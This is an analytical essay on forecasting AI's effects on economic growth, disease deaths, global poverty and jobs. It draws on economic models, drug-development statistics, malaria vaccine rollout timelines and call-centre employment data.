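- When the researchers pooled the forecasts, they treated growth above 10 percent as 10 percent. Some AI experts had forecast far more.
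- They removed answers that contradicted each other, such as a narrow overall forecast from someone who gave a high probability to a very different rapid scenario. This rule is most likely to exclude people who think rapid progress is both likely and important. The paper's text says that it removed 11 to 21 percent of economists' answers, depending on the question, although its detailed table shows 6 to 16 percent.
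- Few participants held the most extreme views about AI, and only 27 worked in the industry.

For Cunningham to be right about these economists, disagreement about progress would have to matter as much as disagreement about effects. If their probabilities still differed by about 8 percentage points, rapid progress would have to add about seven percentage points to growth, instead of the one in the survey. That gap seems too large for a cap or a chart on the screen to explain.

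But Cunningham was comparing a wider range of people than the survey did. Suppose one person gives rapid AI progress a 90 percent chance, another gives it 10 percent, and both think it would raise growth by 15 points. Their growth forecasts then differ by 12 points solely because they disagree about AI progress. Cunningham's explanation may well be right for disagreements between the head of an AI company and a sceptical professor, while the survey's is right for disagreements between two professors.

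A second set of answers supports the survey. In February 2026 the institute put some of the same questions to its LEAP panel. The panel's median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice the figure in the main survey, but the growth forecasts hardly differed. If progress was rapid, LEAP's median economist expected growth of 3.0 percent in 2025–29, compared with 3.3 percent in the main survey.

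None of these results concerns disease, where the balance could be different. LEAP's death forecasts differ threefold between slow and rapid progress, a much bigger gap than for growth. Even so, an 8-point difference in the probability of rapid progress would change the number of deaths expected in 2050 by less than 100,000. Forecasts from experts who disagree about whether poor health systems could deliver new treatments might easily differ by more than that.

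### Adding up tasks

The disagreement about effects follows from different theories of how AI raises output. The most cautious comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who treats AI as a way of doing certain tasks more cheaply. The gain to the whole economy is then roughly:

Productivity gain = share of the economy's costs that AI affects × average saving on those costs

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* explains why Acemoglu expects AI to affect only a small share of the economy. AI quickly learns "easy" tasks, where anyone can check whether the result is right. It does much worse at "hard" ones, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class of teenagers, where success depends on context and may not show for years. Acemoglu expects AI to affect no more than about 5 percent of output. If AI saved 15 percent on that work, productivity would rise by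 a total of 0.75 percent over a decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's own estimate is about 0.07 points a year.

The formula is not very controversial, but people who put different numbers into it get very different answers. *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) compares Acemoglu's result with one based on Anthropic's data about how people use its AI model, Claude. Both start from tasks that make up 18 to 20 percent of wages. Acemoglu's result relies on laboratory experiments in which AI made people 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast, while the usage data suggest it makes them 9 to 12 times as fast. Largely for this reason, the estimates of extra productivity growth differ by a factor of about 16, from 0.06 percentage points a year to around 1.

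The true speed-up probably lies between the two estimates. People choose to give AI the tasks it does well, so the usage data overstate the gain on an average task. But the experiments tested older systems, and AI has improved a great deal since.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

Acemoglu's formula works best for small changes. If AI becomes very good at a large share of the economy's tasks, its effect depends on the tasks it can't do, which economists call weak links or bottlenecks.

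Suppose AI takes over half of all work, measured by cost, and does it for free, while all the workers move to the other half. If the economy needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, output can at most double, however good the AI becomes, because there are only twice as many people doing the remaining work. If people can partly substitute the cheap work for the expensive kind, output can rise further.

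The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. It is zero when the two must be used in fixed proportions. At 0.5, a common assumption in these models, output in the example can rise at most fourfold, while at 1 or above it can rise without limit. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, so economists who agree about what the AI can do can still disagree about whether output has a limit.

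*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) describes a model of this kind by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which AI makes output only 4 percent higher by 2040 and growth might visibly explode after 2100. The essay argues that economists and AI researchers talk past each other largely because economists take weak links so seriously.

### Research that feeds on itself

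In the most optimistic theories, new ideas make an economy richer, a richer economy can pay for more research, and more research produces more ideas. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's review of the literature, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek found that if AI automates both production and research, this loop could make growth accelerate, in some models without limit.

At present, the feedback loop between research and economic growth fades because new ideas get harder to find. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses figures that imply a lasting 10 percent increase in research eventually yields about 3.5 percent more ideas. If those ideas make the economy 3.5 percent richer, it can pay for 3.5 percent more research, which adds another 1.2 percent to the stock of ideas, so each round is about a third the size of the one before.

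Let k be the percentage by which research increases when the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent. The rounds get bigger instead of smaller if:

0.35 × k > 1, or k > 2.9

In the ordinary economy just described, k is 1. Automated research could raise it, because new ideas would improve the AI researchers as well as the economy that pays for them. A company could also add AI researchers by buying computers, without waiting for a new generation of scientists to grow up. Experts mainly disagree about whether k could approach 3. Experiments, factories and other physical steps might keep it low, for the same reason that weak links limit output.

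Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who reviewed the arguments on both sides, put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50 percent if AI can broadly replace human labour. The median economist in the survey expected growth of 3.5 percent if AI outperforms people at most tasks. Both forecasts assume extremely capable AI, so the disagreement is about its effects.

### Which assumptions change the answer?

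Korinek and colleagues built their model for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, to express such disagreements in a common form. It extends Acemoglu's method and covers the US economy up to 2030. Its results depend mostly on three inputs: the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, how much people use it on those tasks, and the productivity gain where they do. The team does not assign probabilities to its scenarios.

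| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work on which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Total output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Yearly growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The model multiplies the inputs, with the productivity gain measured in logarithms. In the extreme scenario, the share of tasks is 2.5 times as large as in the modest one, use is 3 times as high and the gain is about 2.7 times as large. Together, these differences make the direct effect on productivity about 20 times as large. Someone who is moderately more optimistic about each input therefore predicts a much larger effect on the economy.

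Jones worked on both this model and the one in which output is only 4 percent higher by 2040. Both treat tasks as weak links. Their results differ so much largely because they are based on different assumptions about the AI, which is evidence for Cunningham's explanation.

The team surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 to see what ordinary people expect. Respondents disagreed most about the productivity gain. For the share of tasks and for use, the 75th percentile answer was about three times the 25th. For the gain, in the logarithmic form that the model uses, it was about 11 times. About 30 percent of respondents thought AI would save no time on a task suited to it, and 49 percent thought it would cut the time at least in half. Adhikari traced the gap between expert estimates to the productivity gain as well.

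The two sides came to such different conclusions partly because the gain per task depends on both the AI and the workplace. The Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios require AI to be at least as cheap and reliable as a person, but they don't specify how much cheaper. Two economists can both accept the rapid scenario and forecast very different growth if one pictures AI at 90 percent of the cost of a worker and the other at 1 percent. The survey counts this as a disagreement about AI's effects, though Cunningham could reasonably call it a disagreement about AI itself.

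Forecasts also depend on assumptions unrelated to AI's abilities, such as how quickly investors build data centres and other capital when the return on them rises. Korinek and colleagues varied only this assumption in their extreme scenario. If capital responds weakly to higher returns, output in 2030 is 21 percent higher than without AI and the average wage is 9 percent lower. If investors meet all demand for capital at the usual return, output is 43 percent higher and the average wage is 30 percent higher.

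The model leaves out robots and some of the ways research could speed up automation. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been without AI, which the team thinks is probably an underestimate. We therefore can't use the model to judge whether Trammell and Korinek's loop would take off.

All three scenarios start from the same measurements of AI use in mid-2026 and hardly differ before the end of 2027, so we would expect small economic effects today under any of them. The team thinks it may become clear within a year or two which scenario the economy is following. The inputs to watch are what AI can do, how many firms use it, and how much time it saves them, all of which can be measured.

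## How would faster research become fewer deaths?

Medicine has bottlenecks of its own. If AI made laboratory research instant, patients would still have to wait for trials, approval and delivery.

### The path of a new treatment

Researchers who want a new malaria drug usually begin by choosing a target, such as a protein that the parasite needs to survive. They look for a molecule that acts on the target, then test it in cells and animals. If it looks promising, a company or institute tries it in people. Phase I trials check safety and find a dose, Phase II trials look for signs that the drug works, and Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. A regulator then reviews the results. After that, manufacturers have to make the drug in bulk, someone has to buy it, and health workers have to get it to patients.

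The table gives typical figures up to the end of the review. The trial sizes and durations are from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The success rates cover 2014 to 2023 and come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*. The time for early research is an industry average from the consultancy IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). The review times are the FDA's targets.

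| Stage | People in the trial | Typical time | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | None | About 4.5 years | Unknown |
| Phase I | 20 to 100 | Several months | 47% |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 28% |
| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 55% |
| Review | None | 6 to 10 months | 92% |

Multiplying the four success rates gives roughly 6.7 percent, so about one in 15 drugs that enter Phase I reaches the market. In *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) put the usual benchmark at 10 percent and warn that methods based on phase-to-phase transitions, like this one, can be biased. The rates also average over all kinds of disease, and vaccines have historically succeeded more often than most drugs.

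The whole process can take up to 15 years, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). That is longer than the times in the table suggest, partly because developers often stop between trials to study results or raise money. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that these gaps grew by three months in 2025 and that the trials also got longer. The gaps can be much longer for diseases of the poor. The tuberculosis vaccine M72/AS01E roughly halved the risk of disease in a Phase II trial whose final results came out in 2019, but its Phase III trial did not begin until 2024.

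### What would a tenfold speed-up buy?

Suppose a successful drug needs 4 years of discovery, 7 years of trials (including the gaps between them) and 1 year of review. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the total falls from 12 years to 8.4. Even instant discovery would leave 8 years. Halving the length of trials would save almost as much time as the tenfold speed-up in discovery.

| Change | Discovery | Trials | Review | Total years |
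|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 7 | 1 | 12 |
| Discovery ten times as fast | 0.4 | 7 | 1 | 8.4 |
| Trials twice as fast | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Both | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.9 |

Real timelines look similar. Nimbus Therapeutics identified the psoriasis drug zasocitinib in 2020 with the help of machine learning. AIAIAI.FYI expects the FDA to decide on it in early 2027, by which time trials and review would have taken about seven years.

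This calculation follows a drug that works, but nobody knows in advance which drug that will be. A funder who is waiting for a good treatment for some disease also has to wait for a candidate that will eventually succeed. If *n* candidates enter trials each year and each has a chance *p* of reaching the market, the average wait is:

Years until approval = 1 / (n × p) + years of trials and review

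If one candidate enters trials each year and each has a 6.7 percent chance of success, the first successful candidate enters trials after 15 years on average and is approved 8 years later.

| Change | Wait for the winning candidate | Trials and review | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Trials twice as fast | 15 | 4.5 | 19.5 |
| Success rate twice as high | 7.5 | 8 | 15.5 |
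| Ten times as many candidates, all tested | 1.5 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Ten times as many candidates, one tested a year | 15 | 8 | 23 |

Trial length matters most once a working drug exists. Before that, the success rate matters more, and the number of candidates tested could matter more still. AI can produce extra candidates cheaply, but testing ten a year for one disease would require ten Phase I, about five Phase II and at least one Phase III trial every year. The extra candidates are useful only if there are enough money and clinics to run those trials.

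The formula also assumes that candidates succeed or fail independently. If ten drugs all act on the same protein, and blocking that protein does not help patients, all ten will fail. Companies do crowd around the same targets. In 2024, about a quarter of all drug-target pairings involved just 37 targets, according to figures from Daphne Koller, who runs the AI drug company insitro. *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026) discusses her work alongside *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review by Shaywitz, Andreas Bender and others. In the review's modelling, better success rates in trials, especially around Phase II, helped more than equivalent improvements in speed or cost.

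The success rates in the first table show why Phase II is so important. Each approval currently requires about 15 Phase I trials, 7 Phase II trials and 2 Phase III trials. If the Phase I success rate rose from 47 to 75 percent, developers would need fewer Phase I trials but still 7 Phase II trials per approval. Doubling the Phase II success rate would halve the number of trials needed in both phases.

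### A century of biology in ten years

The best-known argument for a much larger gain is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He predicted that "powerful AI" would let medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He meant AI that would do nearly everything biologists do, including inventing methods and directing the people or robots who run experiments.

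Amodei argues that a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are new ways to measure living things or to alter them precisely, such as CRISPR gene editing. He thinks AI could speed up these discoveries at least tenfold. One reason is that the same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that the discoveries depend more on skill than on luck or lengthy experiments. Many could also have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. AI could also work on many of the discoveries in parallel, because they do not depend on each other.

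Making such discoveries at ten times the usual rate for 5 to 10 years would yield 50 to 100 years' worth of them. How much medical progress that produces depends on how the discoveries combine with other work. Suppose they account for half of progress, and the other half continues at its normal speed. If the two halves add up, progress becomes 5.5 times as fast, and ten years yield 55 years' worth. But if every advance needs a new tool and then ordinary work, and the two stages normally take equally long, progress becomes only 1.8 times as fast, and ten years yield 18 years' worth.

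CRISPR itself looks more like the second case. Scientists showed in 2012 that they could program it to edit DNA, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it, for sickle cell disease, in 2023. Amodei would reply that AI would also speed up much of the work done in those 11 years.

He acknowledges several limits. Cells take days or weeks to grow, studies in people can take years, and biological data are often too poor to isolate the effect a researcher cares about. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so he is very sceptical that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in a single year.

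Amodei's boldest claim is about trials. He blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, such as cancer drugs that extend life by a few months. This is statistically sound, because the number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many patients. Regulators also move faster when the benefit is obvious. He points out that the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 won approval in nine months, and he thinks a delay of about one year in total is realistic for a drug that works really well. In the example, a year for trials and review combined would cut the total from 12 years to 5, or to 1.4 if discovery were also ten times as fast.

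COVID-19 was an unusually favourable case. The virus was infecting so many people that trials quickly had enough cases to compare, governments paid for factories before the results were in, and scientists had already spent years on mRNA and on related viruses. Malaria has some of the same advantages. In the worst-affected areas many children catch it every season, and researchers can deliberately infect adult volunteers, see within weeks whether a vaccine protects them, and cure them. But a trial must still run for three years to show that a vaccine protects children for that long. Tuberculosis is harder, because an infected person may not fall ill for years. Amodei's argument is therefore stronger for malaria than for tuberculosis, and weaker still for diseases such as Alzheimer's that develop over decades.

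### Where the critics disagree

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, McCarty argued that slow laboratory experiments are probably the greatest bottleneck in biology. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells can take a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. Experiments also fail for reasons that no one could have predicted by reasoning alone. One London laboratory spent six months discovering that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket had ruined its results. McCarty suggested remedies such as cheaper DNA and bacteria that grow twice as fast. Amodei accepts most of these obstacles, so they disagree largely about whether AI can find ways around them quickly or will have to wait for better laboratories and data.

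Koller's objection matters more for predicting deaths. She divides drug discovery into finding what causes a disease, making a molecule that acts on the cause, and matching the drug to patients. AI has made most of its visible progress on the second task. Phase II failures often have more to do with the first, because the drug acts on its target as designed but patients don't get better, since the target was the wrong one. Koller expects AI to transform health eventually, but only after scientists have measured much more human biology.

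If that is right, many more new molecules would mean more candidates to test but not a higher success rate, and trials would become an even tighter bottleneck. The IQVIA Institute counted 79 new drugs launched worldwide in 2025. If a compressed century meant ten times as many launches a year, then at today's success rates nearly 12,000 candidates would have to enter Phase I and about 1,600 Phase III every year. For Amodei's forecast to come true, either the trial system would have to grow enormously or AI would have to make drugs much more likely to work.

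Current trials suggest that biology determines only part of a trial's length, although Shaywitz argues that the disease sets the pace because doctors have to treat patients and follow them until the outcome is clear. In the Phase III trial of rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs, each patient gets one year of treatment, but the first patient enrolled in September 2026 and the main results are expected in October 2029. Two trials of an asthma antibody called GB-0895 will need at least two years just to enrol their 1,572 patients. Recruitment, paperwork and money account for a large part of these delays, which could shrink without any change in the disease.

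It is unclear whether AI will shrink them. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that health investor Bijan Salehizadeh expects AI to help with statistics and documents, but not with the big job of enrolling patients at hundreds or thousands of sites. Shaywitz is more hopeful about using AI to choose sites and find patients. He also sees promise in early signals, such as a change in the blood that predicts whether a patient will recover. But researchers have to show that a signal predicts the outcome before a regulator will accept it, which can itself take years. A company that pays for this research also helps its competitors, which is a reason for public and charitable funders to pay instead.

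### Have AI-designed drugs done better?

Some evidence now comes from drugs that companies discovered with AI. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found that 80 to 90 percent succeeded in Phase I, far above the historical average, and about 40 percent succeeded in Phase II, which is close to the average for that phase.

A newer analysis, *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026), shows the same pattern. It compared small companies' AI-enabled programmes with other programmes at similar companies. Over the latest three years, 75 percent of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase I, substantially more than the others. In Phase II they did about as well as the others, and too few had completed Phase III to judge.

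Roland reasonably sees the Phase II result as good news, because if AI were merely pushing weak drugs through Phase I, more of them should fail afterwards. If AI raised Phase I success from 47 to 75 percent and changed nothing else, the overall chance of approval would rise from 6.7 to 10.6 percent. However, the comparison may overstate AI's effect. Most of the AI-enabled programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target, and such drugs may be more likely to succeed even without AI. Success rates across the whole industry did not improve.

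The Phase II numbers are also too small to support firm conclusions. IntuitionLabs cites a count, presented at a cancer conference in 2026, of 117 AI-enabled treatments that had entered human trials, of which only 8 had completed Phase II. If 4 drugs out of 10 succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. Researchers would need more than 100 completed Phase II programmes to distinguish reliably between a true rate of 40 percent and one of 28 percent.

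Individual drugs show what the averages conceal:

- **DSP-1181**, for obsessive-compulsive disorder, took less than a year of early research instead of the usual 4.5 years. It entered trials in 2020, and its developers dropped it in 2022.
- **BEN-2293**, for eczema, proved safe in a trial of 91 adults but did not do enough for their itching or inflammation.
- **VRG50635**, for the nerve disease ALS, failed in an early trial. The marker of nerve damage that it was supposed to lower went up.
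- **Rentosertib** is the most encouraging case, because AI found both the target and the molecule. In a Phase II trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo.

By November 2026, the FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug. Zasocitinib may become the first, though the head of research at Nimbus rejects that label because the company used physics simulations as well as machine learning. Investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, according to Primack and Rychlewski. Santoro (2026) argues that the money has transformed the search for molecules, which was never the costly, failure-prone part of making a medicine.

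These results come from drugs that scientists began designing years ago with much weaker AI than today's, so they are poor evidence of what current systems can do in the laboratory. They are more informative about trials, because a molecule designed by a 2026 model will face the same tests in the same kinds of patients. The three most advanced drugs in AIAIAI.FYI's tracker treat lung scarring, psoriasis and asthma, so even if all three succeed, a malaria funder might have no reason to change a grant.

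### From a protein that binds to a death averted

In November 2026 OpenAI showed that its GPT-6 models can design new proteins, a job that usually requires specialised biology models. About 11 percent of the designs bound their targets in laboratory tests. This is remarkable for a general-purpose AI system, but estimating its effect on deaths would require much more evidence.

To work as a medicine, a protein that binds to a target must also change what the target does, reach the right tissue, last long enough in the body, avoid affecting other proteins and be safe. Databases list more than a million molecules known to act on some biological target, while the number of drugs on the market is in the thousands, as Shaywitz notes. Scientists never tried to turn most of those molecules into medicines, so the ratio is not a success rate, but it shows that finding molecules that bind to a target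 is rarely what limits the supply of drugs.

Even if one of the designs bound a malaria protein, a forecaster would still need numbers for every later step, from trials to delivery. The 11 percent figure doesn't provide those numbers, but it does support the assumption of much faster discovery, which saved up to 4 of the 12 years in the earlier example.

### Getting it to patients

Amodei is also optimistic about the last stage, because medicines generally get used once they exist. He is less confident about poor countries, where he expects corruption, weak institutions and distrust of treatments to get in the way.

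The first malaria vaccine shows how long this stage can take. In July 2015 the European Medicines Agency gave a favourable opinion on the vaccine, RTS,S. The World Health Organization (WHO) then called for pilot programmes to find out whether clinics could deliver all four doses and whether some safety signals in the trial were real. The pilots began in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi in 2019. The WHO recommended wider use in October 2021, and Cameroon started the first routine programme outside the pilot countries in January 2024, eight and a half years after the European opinion. Even then, the manufacturer could promise only 18 million doses for 2023 to 2025, enough for about 4.5 million children.

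The second vaccine, R21, moved much faster. Ghana's regulator approved it in April 2023, and Côte d'Ivoire began using it in July 2024, 15 months later. The WHO had already resolved many of its questions through RTS,S, and R21's manufacturer could make 100 million doses a year.

| | Years to approval | Years to first routine use, with the RTS,S lag | With the R21 lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery at today's speed | 12 | 20.5 | 13.3 |
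| Discovery ten times as fast | 8.4 | 16.9 | 9.7 |

Shortening the lag from that of RTS,S to that of R21 saves more than seven years, about twice as much as making discovery ten times as fast. This is one reason Coefficient Giving expects approval and distribution to become the main constraints if AI compresses decades of biology into a few years, and has invited proposals to build trial and regulatory capacity in poorer countries.

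After a treatment is first used, it still has to reach most of the people who need it. Lenacapavir, an injection that protects against HIV for six months, won FDA approval in June 2025 and reached Eswatini and Zambia that November, which was unusually quick. But the initial plan covered only two million people over three years. Price can be an even greater obstacle. The first CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease costs about $2.2 million per patient in the United States, and most people with the disease live in Africa.

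Suppose discovery becomes ten times as fast at the start of 2030. A treatment that researchers begin work on then would win approval in mid-2038 and reach its first patients in late 2039, even with the R21 lag. To affect the hypothetical bed net campaign of 2035, it would have to reach patients by the start of that year, which would mean getting through trials in about 2.4 years instead of seven. That is possible if Amodei is right about drugs that work very well. If he is wrong, the malaria products already in trials will matter more for 2035 than the date of AGI.

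### Fewer deaths than what?

An estimate of deaths averted needs a baseline, which is the number of deaths that would have occurred without the treatment:

Deaths averted = baseline deaths × share of people reached × cut in risk for those reached

If malaria would otherwise kill 66,000 people in the DRC in some future year, a vaccine that reached half of those at risk and cut their risk of death by 40 percent would avert about 13,200 deaths. If better nets and drugs had already cut expected deaths to 33,000, the same vaccine would avert half as many.

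The best-known baselines come from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington. Its forecasting model, published in 2018, covers about 250 causes of death in almost every country. The model links death rates to broad conditions, such as income, schooling and birth rates, and to specific risks and interventions, such as smoking, undernutrition and vaccines. IHME projects each of these factors from past trends, then adds a statistical correction for trends in deaths that the factors do not explain. Its better and worse scenarios assume progress that is unusually fast or slow by past standards. In its 2024 forecast, global life expectancy rises from 73.6 years in 2022 to 78.1 in 2050.

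A forecaster could add AI to such a model as a new intervention with its own start date, coverage and effect. But past trends already include a steady flow of new medicines, so treating every AI-discovered drug as an extra would count some of the benefit twice. The effect of AI should include only treatments that arrive sooner because of it or would never have arrived without it.

Actuaries face the same problem, because insurers and pension funds lose money if they misjudge how long people will live. The Society of Actuaries' *The Potential Impact of AI on Human Longevity* (2025) collects nine essays on how to respond. One argues for a "driver-based" approach, forecasting the separate causes of longer life instead of extending the overall trend. Another recommends testing several scenarios, watching leading indicators and staying conservative in the meantime.

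An old actuarial rule helps show how large an effect AI would need to have. In 1825 Benjamin Gompertz observed that adult death rates rise exponentially with age. They double about every eight years, so halving everyone's death rate adds roughly eight years to life expectancy. For US life expectancy to rise from 79 to 95 by 2100, as the median LEAP expert expects if AI progress is rapid, death rates would have to fall by about three quarters, or 1.8 percent a year. The forecast of 85 under slow progress requires a decline of only about 0.7 percent a year. An actuary can put either rate into a model and compare it with each year's data.

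*Insuring Tomorrow's Cures* (Bhattacharya-Craven and Nabholz, 2026) drew on interviews with 38 experts. Those in insurance expected AI-enabled scans to transform their industry within three to five years, mainly through earlier detection and more accurate pricing. Among treatments, they expected the most disruption from GLP-1 weight-loss drugs, which companies developed without modern AI. These forecasts concern people who can buy insurance, so we can learn little from them about children in the DRC.

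In poor countries, the baseline also depends heavily on aid. Health aid fell by more than a quarter in 2025. Using IHME's model, the Gates Foundation estimated that deaths of children under five would rise from 4.6 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025, the first increase this century. It also estimated that a lasting 20 percent cut in funding would lead to 12 million extra child deaths by 2045, or about 600,000 a year. LEAP's rapid and slow scenarios differ by 1.15 million deaths in 2050. The two figures cover different people and diseases, but aid cuts could plausibly offset much of what a funder hopes to gain from AI, and they would take effect sooner.

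## Are effects on poverty and animal welfare easier to predict?

Forecasts disagree about whether AI would help or harm poor people and farm animals. There is more agreement about malaria, where better medicines might save many people or only a few, but nobody expects them to increase deaths. AI might make it affordable to end extreme poverty, or it might take away jobs that people in poor countries were counting on. It might replace chicken farms or make them cheaper to run. Effects on poverty are easier to forecast in one respect, because companies can change whom they employ without waiting for a clinical trial, so some evidence is already available.

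### Two paths for poor countries

Coefficient Giving describes two possibilities in its call for proposals. In one, AI automates research and much other work, the world economy grows rapidly, and eliminating poverty becomes technically possible. In the other, companies move factories back to rich countries, invest less abroad, and use software for remote work such as phone support and programming. Poor countries then lose jobs and one of the usual routes to becoming richer.

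Ending extreme poverty would already cost little compared with the size of the world economy. If 800 million people each lived on a dollar a day less than the poverty line, making up the difference would cost about $290 billion a year, less than 0.3 percent of world output. If the world economy grew by 7.41 percent a year, Metaculus' median forecast for five years after AGI, that share would halve in about ten years. But the world does not spend 0.3 percent of its output on this now, and it may not spend 0.15 percent then. Without transfers, growth would help the poorest people only if it raised their wages or the prices of what they sell.

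The effect of job losses on poverty depends on tax revenue and demographics as well as the technology. Coefficient Giving points out that governments in poor countries could lose tax revenue as wages shrink and more people need help. The large young populations of South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, usually an economic advantage, could become a burden.

| | Growth path | Job-loss path |
|---|---|---|
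| Ownership | People in poor countries get a share of the returns from AI | Owners in rich countries keep nearly all the returns |
| Taxes | Governments find ways to tax those returns | Revenue falls along with wages, and investors avoid new taxes |
| Aid | Rich countries give more as they grow richer | Aid stays flat or keeps falling |
| Trade | Richer customers buy more from poor countries | Rich countries make more goods and services for themselves |

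A country could also follow different paths in different rows. For example, Kenya might lose remote office work but still sell more tea to richer customers.

### What happens when capital gets expensive?

*Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) models how AI could enrich some countries at the expense of others. It divides the world into 17 regions, each with households that work and save, a government that taxes and spends, and businesses that choose between old and new production methods. The new methods need more capital, such as machines and computers, and less labour. In the main scenario, the share of American income that goes to workers falls ten times as fast as it otherwise would, and capital's share rises from about 34 to 60 percent by 2060.

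An invented example shows why a poor country might not adopt the new methods. A workshop can make the same goods with either ten workers or two workers and a $100,000 machine. In the United States, each worker costs $50,000 a year, and financing the machine costs 10 percent of its price a year. The old method costs $500,000 a year and the new one $110,000, so the American firm buys the machine. In a poor country, each worker costs $2,000 a year, so the old method costs $20,000 and the new one costs $4,000 plus financing. The machine is worth buying there only if financing costs less than 16 percent of its price a year.

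In the simulation, AI itself raises interest rates around the world, because American firms want to invest more while people save less, expecting to be rich later. As rates rise, poorer regions put off adopting the new technology, and investors move their money to places that use it. China can't adopt the most advanced methods until 2046.

By 2050, the US economy is 71 to 75 percent larger than it would have been without the AI boom, but the world economy is almost the same size. Output in the rest of the world must therefore be lower than it would have been, by about 13 percent on average if the United States would otherwise have produced 15 percent of world output. Countries outside the United States that adopt AI early would do better than this average, so the others would do worse. These losses are relative to a future without the boom, and the countries may still be richer than they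 are today.

After about 2050, higher productivity outweighs the shortage of capital, and the world economy grows faster. The pattern is more extreme when Benzell and Ye let capital's share of income rise to 90 percent or more. At first, capital flight leaves Mexico and sub-Saharan Africa unable to afford planned welfare payments. Later, growth is so fast that governments have more tax revenue than the model has uses for. The same AI can therefore look harmful in a forecast for 2040 and helpful in one for 2070, and a child who takes deworming pills in 2027 could be working in both years.

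These results depend heavily on the assumption that using AI requires a lot of capital. Benzell and Ye based the gains from automation on earlier estimates by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, who studied robots in French firms. Robots are expensive to install, but a nurse with a phone can use an AI system without buying a data centre. If much of AI's value reaches poor countries as cheap advice or software, those countries could benefit before interest rates fall. The model also leaves out the benefits of longer lives. I think it is good evidence that AI could hold back poor countries while making the United States richer, but weak evidence about how likely that is.

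The simulation is of little use for predicting effects on aid, because Benzell and Ye tested new payments only to Americans. Its results on taxes are more useful. Paying every American $5,000 a year would greatly help the poorest three quarters if a sales tax or a progressive income tax funded it. If the United States funded it by raising corporate taxes without other countries doing the same, businesses would move abroad and everyone would be worse off. A poor country that tried to tax AI companies on its own could have the same problem. An international agreement on corporate taxes would make that problem easier to solve.

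AI may also leave many people in rich countries worse off. In a version of the simulation where AI mainly benefits the most skilled workers, every low-skilled American born before 2060 ends up worse off, even though the economy grows. Voters who are worse off might not support larger aid budgets, however rich their country becomes.

### Are call centres shrinking or growing?

Call centres are an early test of the job-loss path. In July 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman named customer support as an example of work that would be "totally, totally gone", according to HRD's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*. The evidence since then appears mixed.

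Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) estimates that worldwide call centre employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment has been lower than a year earlier for eight quarters in a row, after no such declines between 2009 and the start of that run. Yet Quiambao (2026), in *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*, reports that the Philippine industry's workforce grew by 4 percent in 2025, from 1.62 to 1.68 million.

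Both figures can be correct because they cover different places, dates and jobs. The worldwide decline began in rich countries, and work can move to the Philippines while the total shrinks. For example, if the world had 10 million call-centre jobs, a 5.3 percent fall would eliminate 530,000 of them. The Philippines could add 60,000 over the same period if other countries lost 590,000. The Philippine figure also includes back-office work.

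The move from rich to poorer countries probably isn't the whole explanation. Revelio Labs also finds that call-centre employment in middle-income countries has stalled or declined since the launch of ChatGPT, while other office work there has continued to grow. Asia News Network's *Meet the AI chatbots replacing India's call-centre workers* (2025) reports that hiring has plummeted in India's outsourcing industry, which employs 1.65 million people. The Philippines may be doing unusually well, or the broader job category used in its figures may hide losses in phone support.

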